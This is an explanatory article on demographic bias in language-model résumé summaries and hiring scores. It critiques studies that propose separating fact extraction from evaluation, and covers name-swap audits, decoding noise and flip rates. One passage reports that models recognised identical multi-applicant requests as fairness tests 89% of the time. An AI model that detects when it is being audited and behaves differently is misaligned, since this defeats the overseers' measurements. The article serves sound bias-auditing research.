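# Separating Fact Extraction from Evaluation in AI Summaries to Reduce Demographic Bias

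## How a summary can carry bias into a decision

Organisations use language models to condense documents about people, such as résumés, care records and applications, into short summaries for whoever has to decide about the person. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys that put the share of companies using AI for recruitment at 62%. A summary can change with the name, gender or age of the person it describes, even when nothing else in the document changes. If that change affects the decision, people with the same qualifications get different outcomes because of who they appear to be. One proposed remedy is to extract the facts from the document in one step and judge them in a separate step.

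Denise Reed, an invented applicant, wants to manage a medical clinic. According to her résumé, she worked at a clinic's front desk for six years, earned a bookkeeping certificate, scheduled shifts for eight receptionists, and coordinated the move of patient records to a new computer system. A language model receives the résumé and the job advertisement and writes a four-sentence summary. A hiring manager, or a second model, reads the summary and scores her from 1 to 10. Applicants who score 7 or higher get an interview.

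Now suppose the same résumé arrives under the name Thomas Reed. The new name can affect the score in three places:

- Selection. Four sentences cannot hold everything. The model might keep the bookkeeping certificate for Thomas and drop it for Denise, and both summaries would still be accurate.
- Wording. Thomas "directed" the records move, while Denise "helped colleagues" with it.
- Judgement. The same facts in the same words lead to "ready to run a clinic" for Thomas and "would suit a supporting role" for Denise. This can happen in the summary's own verdict, or later, when someone turns the summary into a score.

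A name is the most obvious demographic cue, but pronouns also indicate gender and a graduation year indicates age. Membership of a women's sports club is a proxy, meaning a detail from which a reader can infer a demographic attribute.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of AI résumé summaries changes with the applicant's apparent race or gender. They modelled their tests on interviews with companies that use language models to rank résumés and then summarise the best-ranked ones. They compared summaries by six models from 2023 and 2024 on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and how favourably they portrayed the person. HR staff separately confirmed that these measures track differences they care about. Changing gender made almost no difference. Changing race produced a statistically significant difference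 in about 17% of comparisons for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, and in almost none for Command-R. The résumés also included extracurricular activities chosen to signal race or gender, so some of the difference may reflect different content. None of the five measures would directly show that one summary had kept a certificate that another dropped.

### Facts and evaluation

Factual extraction is the step that pulls statements out of a source document, each traceable to a passage in it. Evaluative synthesis is the step that says what the facts amount to, for example how well an applicant suits a job. Two sentences about Reed show the difference:

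- "The applicant scheduled shifts for eight receptionists." Anyone can check this against the résumé.
- "The applicant's experience prepares them well to manage a clinic." No line of the résumé contains this. It depends on what the reader thinks managing a clinic takes.

"The applicant led a team" is harder to classify. If the résumé has the line "led a team of eight", the sentence is plain extraction. Reed's résumé has only "scheduled shifts" and "coordinated the move". Scheduling other people's work is arguably leading them, but it could also be clerical work for a manager who did the leading. The sentence looks like a fact but contains a judgement about rank and initiative, which matter to an employer filling a management post. If a model writes it for Thomas and not for Denise, the summary is biased in a sentence that most people would take as fact.

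Careful readers also disagree about such sentences. The proposal to split the two steps comes from *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of résumé summaries written under eight different names. One author and two language models separately sorted 50 sentences that an automatic fact-checker had flagged as doubtful. They agreed on most, and disagreed mainly about whether a sentence added framing or made a claim the résumé didn't support, which is the same question "led a team" raises.

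### Testing with names

A name swap is a test that changes only the name (or the stated gender, race or age) in a document and compares the outputs. The method is older than language models. In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under racially distinctive names, and callback rates differed substantially. Because the qualifications stay constant, only the name can explain a systematic gap. Current audits put a language model in the employer's place. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively White name. However, according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a name rarely points to a single attribute, and the same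 first name may suggest race, class and age together.

When a test uses more than two names, the outputs for one document under all the names form a matched group. For example, summarizing Reed's résumé under eight names gives a matched group of eight summaries. Outputs are compared only within their group, so differences between résumés cannot distort the comparison.

A language model computes probabilities for the next word and usually picks randomly among the likely ones, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Even without this randomness, software and hardware details can change the result. These differences between repeated runs are called decoding noise. If Denise's résumé scores 7 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, a one-point gap between Denise and Thomas is not evidence of bias. A difference between names suggests bias only if it is larger than the difference between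 repeated runs.

One way to apply this rule is to run many documents twice under the same name and set a threshold that 95% of the differences stay below. A case whose output changes by more than this threshold is a tail case. About 5% of same-name pairs exceed the threshold by definition, so the test is whether name swaps exceed it clearly more often.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) scored 572 CVs for 11 jobs with several current models, seven times each, and drew up five-person shortlists. Even when the CVs were unchanged, an average run left out 29.6% of the people on the reference shortlist with GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a name or a demographic label to a CV pushed between 24.5% and 50.0% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five with GPT-6 Luna, and between 3.7% and 14.8% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison is rough, because the reruns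 re-scored everyone and the label tests re-scored one candidate at a time. Still, an auditor who ran each CV once would have blamed demographics for a good deal of change that occurs without any added name or label.

Noise can also hide a real effect. Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant shift in average score or rank, and Ul Haq and colleagues warn against reading this as a clean result. They also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Its scores varied about an eighth as much between runs as GPT-6 Luna's, and there the test did pick up demographic effects, of at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's estimated effects were of similar size and disappeared in its noise. (All of these are scores that models gave directly to CVs, with no summary in between.)

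A difference between groups must exceed the noise between reruns, but that alone doesn't show that demographics caused it. Laya, another model in the same audit, gave identical answers on every rerun but reacted to almost any edit. Adding a single line to a CV removed between 11.8% and 23.5% of its shortlist, including when the line was "Male" or "White". To guard against this, Seshadri and colleagues added two further baselines to their ranking tests: swapping one name for another from the same group, and introducing ten typing errors. Some ranking models reacted about as strongly to these as to a change of race or gender.

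### Equal averages, different results

Differences between names that remain after averaging out the noise over repeated runs can take two forms. Directional bias is a consistent advantage or disadvantage for one demographic group. Symmetric instability means that results change with the name, although no group gains or loses on average. The invented scores below are for four résumés, each submitted under both names, with 7 as the cut-off for an interview.

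| Résumé | As Thomas Reed | As Denise Reed, with directional bias | As Denise Reed, with symmetric instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

With directional bias, Denise scores one point lower than Thomas on every résumé and gets one interview to his two. Comparing group averages or interview rates will reveal this. With symmetric instability, both names average 6.5 and get two interviews each, so the same audit finds no difference. But all four decisions depend on the name, because résumés 1 and 3 get an interview only under Thomas, and résumés 2 and 4 only under Denise. Only a comparison within each matched group can detect this.

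### Why variation without a losing group can be a wrong

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea that an individual can have a complaint whatever the averages. It defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. For someone with attribute a and other features x, the probability of each outcome y must satisfy P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a), where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after changing the attribute to a′ along with everything the attribute causes. Because the condition compares probabilities, two runs that differ by chance do not violate it. Leaving the attribute out of the data does not guarantee that the condition holds. In the paper's example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars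 but have no more accidents than anyone else, so they pay more even though the insurer never looks at race. A name swap tests less than the full definition because it changes the name but leaves schools, jobs and hobbies as they were. It resembles the "counterfactual token fairness" of *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), which swaps identity words in a text and is described there as catching only some of the problems. A model can therefore pass every name swap and still treat people differently because of how their race or gender has affected their résumé.

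All four decisions in the last column of the table violate counterfactual fairness. It is less clear whether they are also wrong simply because they are arbitrary. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022) start from the view, which *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also reports, that a single employer's arbitrary choice wrongs nobody merely by being arbitrary. An employer who hires people by the colour of their shoelaces serves their own interests badly, but applicants have no right to demand that employers serve those interests well. But if many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, they all reject the same person. Shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion doesn't provide one. This holds even if the people shut out share no race or gender and the tool passes every standard fairness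 test.

Nghiem and colleagues cite this argument to show that symmetric instability is a harm, but it only partly supports them. Creel and Hellman's objection applies when a widely used model marks down the same person again and again. If Denise loses one application because of her name and wins the next for the same reason, nobody has shut her out of anything. Creel and Hellman even recommend adding some randomness to selection so that the same people don't always lose. The remaining objection in such cases is that a name decided the outcome, which is more serious than shoelaces deciding it when the name signals race or gender.

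Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim about scale. With a fixed number of jobs, they argue, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would, because once the top candidate takes one job, the runner-up gets the next. Who ends up jobless may change, but they see no general reason to expect that whole groups will fare worse. Bone and colleagues had ten recent models choose between pairs of applicants and measured the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten would usually pass over. The share was 5.6% before the further training that turns the models into usable assistants and 17.3% after it. After that training, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, varying mostly by age. Much of the overall rise came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is hardly arbitrary.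 The experiment also measured callbacks rather than jobs, so it doesn't refute Hedden and Raghavan, but it does make it harder to assume that a person rejected by one model will do better with another.

### The proposal

Today's usual arrangement is the single-pass summary: one model call reads the source and writes both facts and evaluation. Nghiem and colleagues suggest three changes:

1. Monitor facts and evaluation separately, so that stable facts cannot mask an unstable verdict.
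2. Produce them in separate steps. In such a split pipeline, extraction and evaluation are separate model calls or separate components, and the second sees only what the first passes on.
3. Send tail cases to a person.

These are design suggestions. The study's own experiments used single-pass summaries and did not include a split pipeline.

Separating extraction from evaluation could reduce bias in two ways. The evaluation step never receives the candidate's name, so the name can't directly affect the evaluation, and the extraction step has less room for flattering or belittling phrases because it doesn't include a verdict. But the extraction step still processes the whole résumé, including the name. It can omit Denise's certificate as easily as a single-pass summary can, and the evaluation step can't detect the omission. Demographic proxies may also pass through as facts.

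The case in favour also fails to separate the effect of splitting the pipeline from the effect of hiding the name. If scores vary less between Thomas and Denise when the evaluation step doesn't receive the name, hiding the name may explain the entire reduction, and that can be done without a split. To find out whether the split itself reduces demographic variation in decisions, a fair test would compare split and single-pass systems with the name visible in both, and again with the name hidden in both. It would measure who gets the interview as well as how the summary reads.

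## Résumé summaries written under eight different names

Nghiem and colleagues based their proposal on one large experiment, in which four language models summarised the same résumés for the same jobs under eight different names. They concluded that the factual sentences stayed largely stable while the evaluative sentence varied with the name. If so, evaluation is the step to isolate. However, their figures on word choice don't show this difference, and they mostly used different instruments to measure the two kinds of sentence.

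### The experiment

The four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, all date from 2024. The résumés are synthetic, but their career histories come from OpenResume, a dataset derived from anonymised résumés. Under each job, the researchers listed one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social duty, all copied word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Every applicant has a bachelor's degree. There are 1,073 résumés with 232 job titles. Most résumés have five versions, with the same career but different duties, which makes 5,118 versions in total. The researchers matched each version with three real job advertisements for similar work.

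The names represent White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Each of the eight groups has 40 first names, but each race has only one surname (Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang). So every swap between groups changes the first name, but only a swap between races also changes the surname.

Each model summarised every combination twice to measure decoding noise. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, so only software and hardware effects should cause differences between the two runs. The total was 982,656 summaries, from 5,118 versions, three advertisements, eight names, two runs and four models.

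The prompt asked for exactly four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only the duties in the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how that experience fits the job. The model wrote all four in one call, so these are single-pass summaries with the facts and the evaluation in fixed places.

The prompt also told the models to leave out the applicant's name and to write "they". Of the summaries, 99.6% omitted the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. A reader therefore sees no name, and the name can affect the summary only through the model that wrote it. The researchers dropped summaries with the wrong number of sentences and matched groups that didn't cover all eight names, then analysed the remaining 928,568 summaries.

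### Length, tone and word choice

Average summary length ranged from 85 words and punctuation marks for Gemma to 119 for Llama. Within each model, the average lengths for the eight name groups differed by at most 0.71. Sentiment, which the word-list program VADER scores from −1 to 1, differed by at most 0.01. Many of these differences are statistically significant because there are so many summaries, but they are too small to matter to an applicant.

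These are comparisons of averages, though, so they would miss symmetric instability. Word overlap is more informative because it compares summaries within a matched group. For two sentences with word sets A and B, it is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in total:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, "The applicant scheduled shifts for receptionists" and "The applicant organised shifts for receptionists" share five of their seven distinct words, so their overlap is 0.71. Nghiem and colleagues computed the average overlap between summaries written under different names and subtracted the average overlap between two runs under the same name. The difference measures how much changing the name alters the wording beyond decoding noise.

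| Drop in word overlap | Sentence 1 (facts) | Sentence 2 (facts) | Sentence 3 (facts) | Sentence 4 (evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.050 |

In all four models, the wording of sentence 3 changes at least as much as the wording of sentence 4, so there is no jump where the facts end and the evaluation begins. The change does grow from sentence 1 to sentence 3, but this could be because a language model bases each word on the words before it, so a small early difference can lead to larger ones later.

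### Are the factual sentences stable?

To check the facts, the researchers used MiniCheck, a small model that estimates the probability that a document supports a sentence. They scored each of the first three sentences against the résumé. For each matched group, they subtracted the lowest of the eight probabilities from the highest. In sentence 1 this difference averaged between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the model. In sentence 3 it averaged 0.09 for Gemma, 0.12 for Llama, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini.

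A range of 0.30 is large for something described as stable. One name's sentence might score 0.95 and another's 0.65, for example. But the range isn't good evidence that names change the facts, because the researchers give no comparable figure for repeated runs under one name. GPT-4o-mini was the noisiest of the four models on the agency measure described below, and the gap between the highest and lowest of eight scores will be wide even if the differences are random.

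Low scores also rarely meant that a model had made something up. One author sorted 50 doubtful sentences by hand, all of them third sentences, and judged that 40 were faithful paraphrases, seven added some evaluative framing, and three asserted something the résumé didn't support. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the same sentences and gave similar counts. Most of the variation in this score therefore probably reflects MiniCheck's trouble with paraphrase. The sample was too small to show whether invented content appears more often under some names than others.

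MiniCheck also cannot detect omissions. A résumé with three jobs lists twelve duties, and a three-sentence summary won't cover them all. If the summary for Thomas Reed mentions the move of patient records and the one for Denise Reed leaves it out, both can get a perfect score.

The researchers came closest to testing selection when they used a classifier to sort every sentence into one of the four kinds of duty. The mix of duties differed between name groups by at most 1.5 percentage points. This again compares averages, so if a model dropped a managerial duty for Denise on one résumé and for Thomas on the next, the two omissions would cancel out. The researchers did not track which duties each summary kept. Their results support the claim that the factual sentences are mostly accurate whatever the name, but don't establish that the eight summaries of one résumé contain the same facts.

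### Agency and subjectivity in the evaluative sentence

Nghiem and colleagues used two other measures for sentence 4. Agency is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the sentence portrays the person as active and decisive. Subjectivity is also scored from 0 to 1, by TextBlob, a program that looks up words in a list.

Here they did compare name swaps with decoding noise. They set each model's tail threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences between its repeated runs, counted how often a name swap produced a larger difference, and divided that rate by 5%, the rate for repeated runs. A ratio of 1 means that changing the name causes large differences no more often than rerunning the model does, and a ratio of 2 means it causes them twice as often, or about 10% of the time.

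| Agency in sentence 4 | Repeated runs with identical scores | Tail threshold | Across-name to within-name ratio, by name group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 0.327 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 0.227 | 1.39–1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6% | 0.169 | 1.60–1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.4% | 0.282 | 1.29–1.40 |

With Gemma, a name swap produced a tail case in roughly 8% to 9% of comparisons instead of 5%. The differences went in both directions. In the pairing with the highest ratio, Asian men and White women, one name received a much higher agency score in 4.6% of swaps and the other did in 5.0%. Hispanic, Asian and White women's names appeared most often among the tail cases, but no group consistently scored higher. This symmetric instability persisted with thresholds at the 90th and 99th percentiles.

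GPT-4o-mini's ratio of about 1 is less reassuring than it looks, because its output was noisy even when the name stayed the same. Rerunning it under the same name moved the agency score by 0.079 on average, and swapping the name moved it by about as much. For Gemma, a rerun moved the score by 0.025, and a swap moved it by a little under 0.05 in the most affected pairings. GPT-4o-mini's sentences therefore varied more in total, although changing the name had no noticeable effect beyond that noise.

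That level also depends on how a model is run. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, used the setting that should make outputs most repeatable. Repeated runs never disagreed for three of the four locally run models, but they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases for the fourth and for a model hosted by a provider. In the résumé experiment, GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers and the other three models ran on the researchers' own hardware, so the contrast between GPT-4o-mini and the others may partly reflect the set-up.

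A more serious problem is that the baseline compares two runs under the same name, which have identical input, whereas a name swap always changes some of the text. To show that race or gender causes the differences, the experiment would also need swaps between names from the same group, which Seshadri and colleagues included in their ranking tests.

Nghiem and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this point. Pairs of names from the same race produced fewer tail cases than pairs from different races, and the difference in length between two names had no effect. They infer that the demographic contrast is responsible, not the form of the name. But in their design, two names from the same race also share a surname, so less of the text changes. Matching names on gender made almost no difference, and names that match on gender but not race have no words in common. The results therefore fit a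 reaction to the amount of changed text about as well as a reaction to race.

### What the scores pick up

In one published example, Llama summarizes the résumé of an applicant for a chief executive post. Under an Asian woman's name, sentence 4 of the summary mentions "the ability to direct staff" and to work with the board and stakeholders, and its agency score is 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it mentions "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scores 0.90. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as a shift from having a capacity to owning a responsibility.

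That reading is possible, but a hiring manager might well find "direct staff" the more active phrase. The clearer difference is in content. Only one of the sentences mentions finances, and only the other mentions the board. The example for GPT-4o-mini is similar: under one name the sentence cites project management and system implementation, and under the other it cites user consultation. These are choices about which experience to mention, even though they occur in the sentence that counts as evaluation. (The examples come from the 100 largest differences for each model, so they are extreme cases.)

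Subjectivity is a cruder measure. Llama wrote two nearly identical sentences about an electrical engineer, and one scored 1 while the other scored 0. The sentence that scored 1 also called the listed tasks "key responsibilities of the role", and TextBlob treats words such as "key" as opinion. For Gemma, 94.8% of repeated runs had identical subjectivity scores, which lowered the threshold to 0.042, so almost any change counts as a tail case.

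### Comparing facts with evaluation

Testing whether evaluation is less stable than fact requires a measure that covers both. Nghiem and colleagues applied MiniCheck only to the factual sentences (1 to 3), and measured agency and subjectivity only in the evaluative sentence (4). Factual sentences can also differ in agency, as "led a team" and "scheduled shifts" do, but the researchers didn't test for this. They measured length, sentiment and word overlap in all four sentences. Of these measures, only word overlap has a baseline from repeated runs, and it does not show that the evaluation was less stable than the facts.

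The model wrote all four sentences in a single call, basing each one on those before it. If sentence 3 mentions budgets under one name and meetings under another, sentence 4 may differ as a result. The variation in the evaluation would then have started in the facts, and a separate extraction step would pass it on. Researchers could test this by fixing the first three sentences and having a model write only the fourth under each name. If the fourth sentence still varied more across names than across repeated runs, the evaluation would itself be a source of instability. This experiment did not include that test. The study's hiring scores do give some separate support to the headline finding, since judges disagreed more across names when they saw only the evaluative sentence.

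### Which résumés are most affected

The researchers also looked for features that make a tail case more likely, and the clearest was the number of jobs on the résumé. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a tail case by 1.17 to 1.58, depending on the model and the measure, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the eight combinations. Each job adds four duties, so a résumé with more jobs gives the model more to choose from for its four-sentence summary. This is consistent with selection causing some of the variation, although the researchers didn't test that.

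A close match between résumé and advertisement lowered the risk in six of the eight combinations, and a longer text lowered it in seven. The length of the advertisement had no effect. Instability was highest in occupations that involve leadership, decisions or judgement about people. Denise Reed's application to manage a clinic, with only front-desk experience, would be a likely candidate for instability because the job is managerial and the match is loose. Most of the affected résumés were also unstable when the name stayed the same.

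### An earlier audit of résumé summaries

Seshadri and colleagues found differences in average scores between racial groups in five of their six models, but this conflicts less with the later study than it first appears. For each model, measure and type of summary, they tested whether the average differed between two groups of names. The figure of about 17% for Mixtral is the share of these tests that reached statistical significance, not the share of summaries that changed, and it doesn't measure how large the differences were. Nghiem and colleagues also found many statistically significant differences in length and sentiment, but dismissed them because they were tiny. Both audits included Llama 3.1 8B.

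The two designs also use different signals. Seshadri and colleagues used the surname Williams throughout, so only the first name and the extracurricular activities varied. The activities are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers report similar trends in a second set of 1,175 résumés from a public collection, to which they added names but no activities.

The prompt asked for a paragraph of 100 or 200 words about the résumé and the person's suitability for the role. The summaries therefore mix facts with evaluation, and the results can't show which of them varied. Tests of averages also can't detect symmetric instability.

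In the earlier audit, six HR professionals compared 200 pairs of summaries that differed in a single respect, such as whether they stressed individual impact or contributions to a team. Three slightly preferred the emphasis on individual impact, and one strongly disliked it. Portraying an applicant as more decisive will help with some readers and hurt with others, so a change in agency score isn't consistently good or bad for the applicant.

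### Newer models and other kinds of audit

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the summary experiment on models from 2026. Audits of newer models have mostly tested decisions rather than summaries, but they suggest that the 2024 figures may not apply to these models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Llama 3.1 8B gave different callback decisions to the two names in 15% of pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. Gemma 4 31B, a larger successor to the model with the highest ratios in the résumé experiment, gave different decisions in only 2.3% of pairs. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The audit ran each profile only once, so an unknown part of these percentages is noise.

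An audit's design can affect its outcome as much as the bias it is meant to detect. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time.

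The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. On these estimates, position matters at least about as much as demographics, but the margin of error is too wide to say it matters more.

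Vohra and Ravikiran also found a misleading gap under one rewording of the instructions. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on the five-point scale, against 3.43 for those with White names, but the schedule for this part of the test had given Black names weaker applications. The gap almost disappeared once both groups had the same applications. The résumé experiment avoids this error because every résumé appears under all eight names.

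The audit also showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for. They described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but never did so for single applications. This favours designs that show the model one résumé per request, as Nghiem and colleagues did. But the audit compared group averages and collected only numbers, so it can't rule out symmetric instability in these newer models' decisions, let alone in their summaries.

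The closest later work on text again uses older models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models write hiring recommendations of up to three sentences and counted adjectives expressing warmth or agency. One experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, varied the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Changing only the name, title and pronouns made a small but significant difference in one of 16 comparisons. Changing the descriptive words had clear effects in most models, partly because the models repeated them.

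In the same experiment, the models also estimated salaries. With the descriptive words held constant and the model in the role of an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models. In those three models, the name significantly affected the salary estimate but not the balance of warm and agentic adjectives.

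## Hiring scores based on résumés, full summaries and evaluative sentences

To test whether differences in wording change hiring decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two language models score the applicants in place of a hiring manager. When the models were given only the evaluative sentence, their scores for the same résumé varied more across names than when they were given the résumé or the whole summary, although hardly any name group gained or lost on average. The researchers conclude that summarising turns directional bias into symmetric instability. But the models scoring summaries no longer saw a name, and the researchers did not measure how much scores vary when the name stays the same.

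### Two judges and three conditions

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024. Each read a job description and a text about the applicant, then gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and fit. Fit means overall suitability for the job, and the results below use it unless they say otherwise. The text about the applicant took three forms:

- the original résumé
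- sentence 4 of the summary, which contains the evaluation
- the full four-sentence summary

Each condition covered 5,000 matched groups, or 40,000 texts, and no human recruiters scored any of them. The main results use summaries written by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences had varied most with the name. The appendix repeats the exercise with summaries by GPT-4o-mini.

### Calculating the flip rate

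Suppose an applicant needs a fit score of 6 to get an interview. If k of the eight names in a matched group reach 6, then 8 − k do not. Every name that passes forms a pair with every name that fails, so k(8 − k) pairs get different decisions. Eight names make 28 pairs in total, which gives

flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

Suppose Denise Reed's résumé is submitted under eight names and scores 7, 6, 6, 5, 6, 5, 7 and 6. Six names pass and two fail, so the flip rate is 6 × 2 / 28, or 43%. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rate is zero. The smallest rate above zero is 25%, when one name gets a different decision from the other seven. The largest is 57%, when the names split four and four.

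The researchers averaged this rate over all groups, and the averages look small because most groups have a rate of zero. An average of 10.2%, the highest in the table below, means that between 18% and 41% of the groups contained both a pass and a fail.

### Results for the two judges

The score range is the highest fit score in a matched group minus the lowest. These figures are for Gemma's summaries.

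| Judge | Text | Average score range | Groups with any difference | Groups differing by two or more points | Flip rate at a cut-off of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Résumé | 0.35 | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
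| Gemma 2 9B | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Full summary | 0.42 | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Showing only the evaluative sentence instead of the résumé roughly doubled the score range with the Gemma judge but widened it by only 40% with the GPT judge. Large disagreements became about two and a half times as common with both judges. Nghiem and colleagues write that the range "roughly doubles" and the share of large disagreements triples, which overstates the change in range for the GPT judge and the increase in disagreements for both.

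Scores were about as stable with full summaries as with résumés, varying slightly less for GPT-4o-mini and slightly more for Gemma. Both judges' scores varied clearly less with the full summary than with the evaluative sentence alone. The average range was 0.27 points narrower for GPT-4o-mini and 0.30 points narrower for Gemma, far more than chance would produce. Decisions are therefore likely to be less stable when a model's evaluation is passed on without the facts behind it.

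The flip rates should be compared with caution, because a cut-off of 6 isn't equally demanding in the three conditions. The GPT judge's average fit score was about 5.6 for résumés, 6.3 for evaluative sentences and 7.0 for full summaries. With résumés, the average applicant is on the border between a 5 and a 6, where a one-point change alters the decision. With full summaries, the average is about a point above the cut-off, so the lower flip rate may partly reflect generous scoring. However, when the researchers tried other cut-offs, the flip rates for résumés and full summaries stayed close together, and evaluative sentences produced clearly more flips at cut-offs from about 4 to 8.

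### Why the directional bias disappeared

When the GPT judge read résumés, it gave the highest average fit scores to Black and Hispanic women's names (5.66 each) and the lowest to White men's names (5.50). The difference is statistically significant but tiny, since the name group accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also found that models favoured minority groups when selecting between equally qualified candidates, possibly because developers had over-corrected for earlier bias.

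The gap between the highest and lowest group averages shrank to 0.04 points with the evaluative sentence alone and to 0.02 with the full summary. Nghiem and colleagues write that the evaluative sentence eliminates the directional bias. Their appendix fully supports this only for summaries by GPT-4o-mini, where none of the six tests (two judges, three scores each) found a difference between name groups. For Gemma's summaries, five of the six tests still found a difference when the judges read only the evaluative sentence, though in four of those five it was even smaller than with résumés. With full summaries, no test found a difference, whichever model wrote them.

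The simplest explanation is that the judges were no longer given the name. The paper doesn't say explicitly what they were given in the résumé condition, and the published scoring prompt has a slot only for a summary. But the example résumé in the appendix begins with the applicant's name. The eight versions of a résumé are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between name groups could hardly have come from anything but the name. The summaries contained no names, because the researchers discarded the few that still had one.

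Moving from the résumé to the summary therefore both shortened the text the judge saw and removed the name. Deleting the name from the résumé would also have removed the directional bias, because the eight versions would then have been identical. The result does show that the summary writers, who saw the name, passed on almost no consistent advantage for any group, but it doesn't show that summarising removed the bias.

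### How much of the instability is noise?

The researchers compared how much the summaries' wording changed when the name was swapped with how much it changed across repeated runs under the same name. They made no such comparison for the scores, and they confirm in the appendix that the score ranges and flip rates are not adjusted for ordinary variation. They already had two versions of every summary, so they could have scored both versions under each name and used the difference as a baseline.

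A range across eight scores is very sensitive to noise. If a judge's scores did not depend on names but were one point off the usual score one time in twenty, the chance that all eight scores in a group were the usual one would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The other 34% of groups would show a difference between names caused only by noise. In the experiment, between 27% and 57% of groups showed a difference.

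Model judges are often at least that noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on 29 tasks. On average, 13.3% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and the model ran at its default temperature, which allows random choices between likely words. Temperature zero, the most repeatable setting, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one. Nghiem and colleagues report temperature zero for the summaries but give no setting for the judges.

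Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges from the Gemini and Claude families at temperature zero. Their verdicts changed between identical runs on 0.13% of items for a Claude Haiku model and on 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure reached about 40% on close calls, which in hiring would include applicants near the cut-off.

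The hiring simulation strongly suggests that noise affects the hiring scores. In GPT-4o-mini's evaluative sentences, changing the name had altered the agency score no more than rerunning the model did. If names were the main cause of unstable hiring scores, these sentences should have produced steadier scores than Gemma's, but they didn't. The GPT judge's average range was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini's evaluative sentences and 0.74 for Gemma's, and the share of groups whose scores differed by two or more points was almost the same (13.7% and 14.0%).

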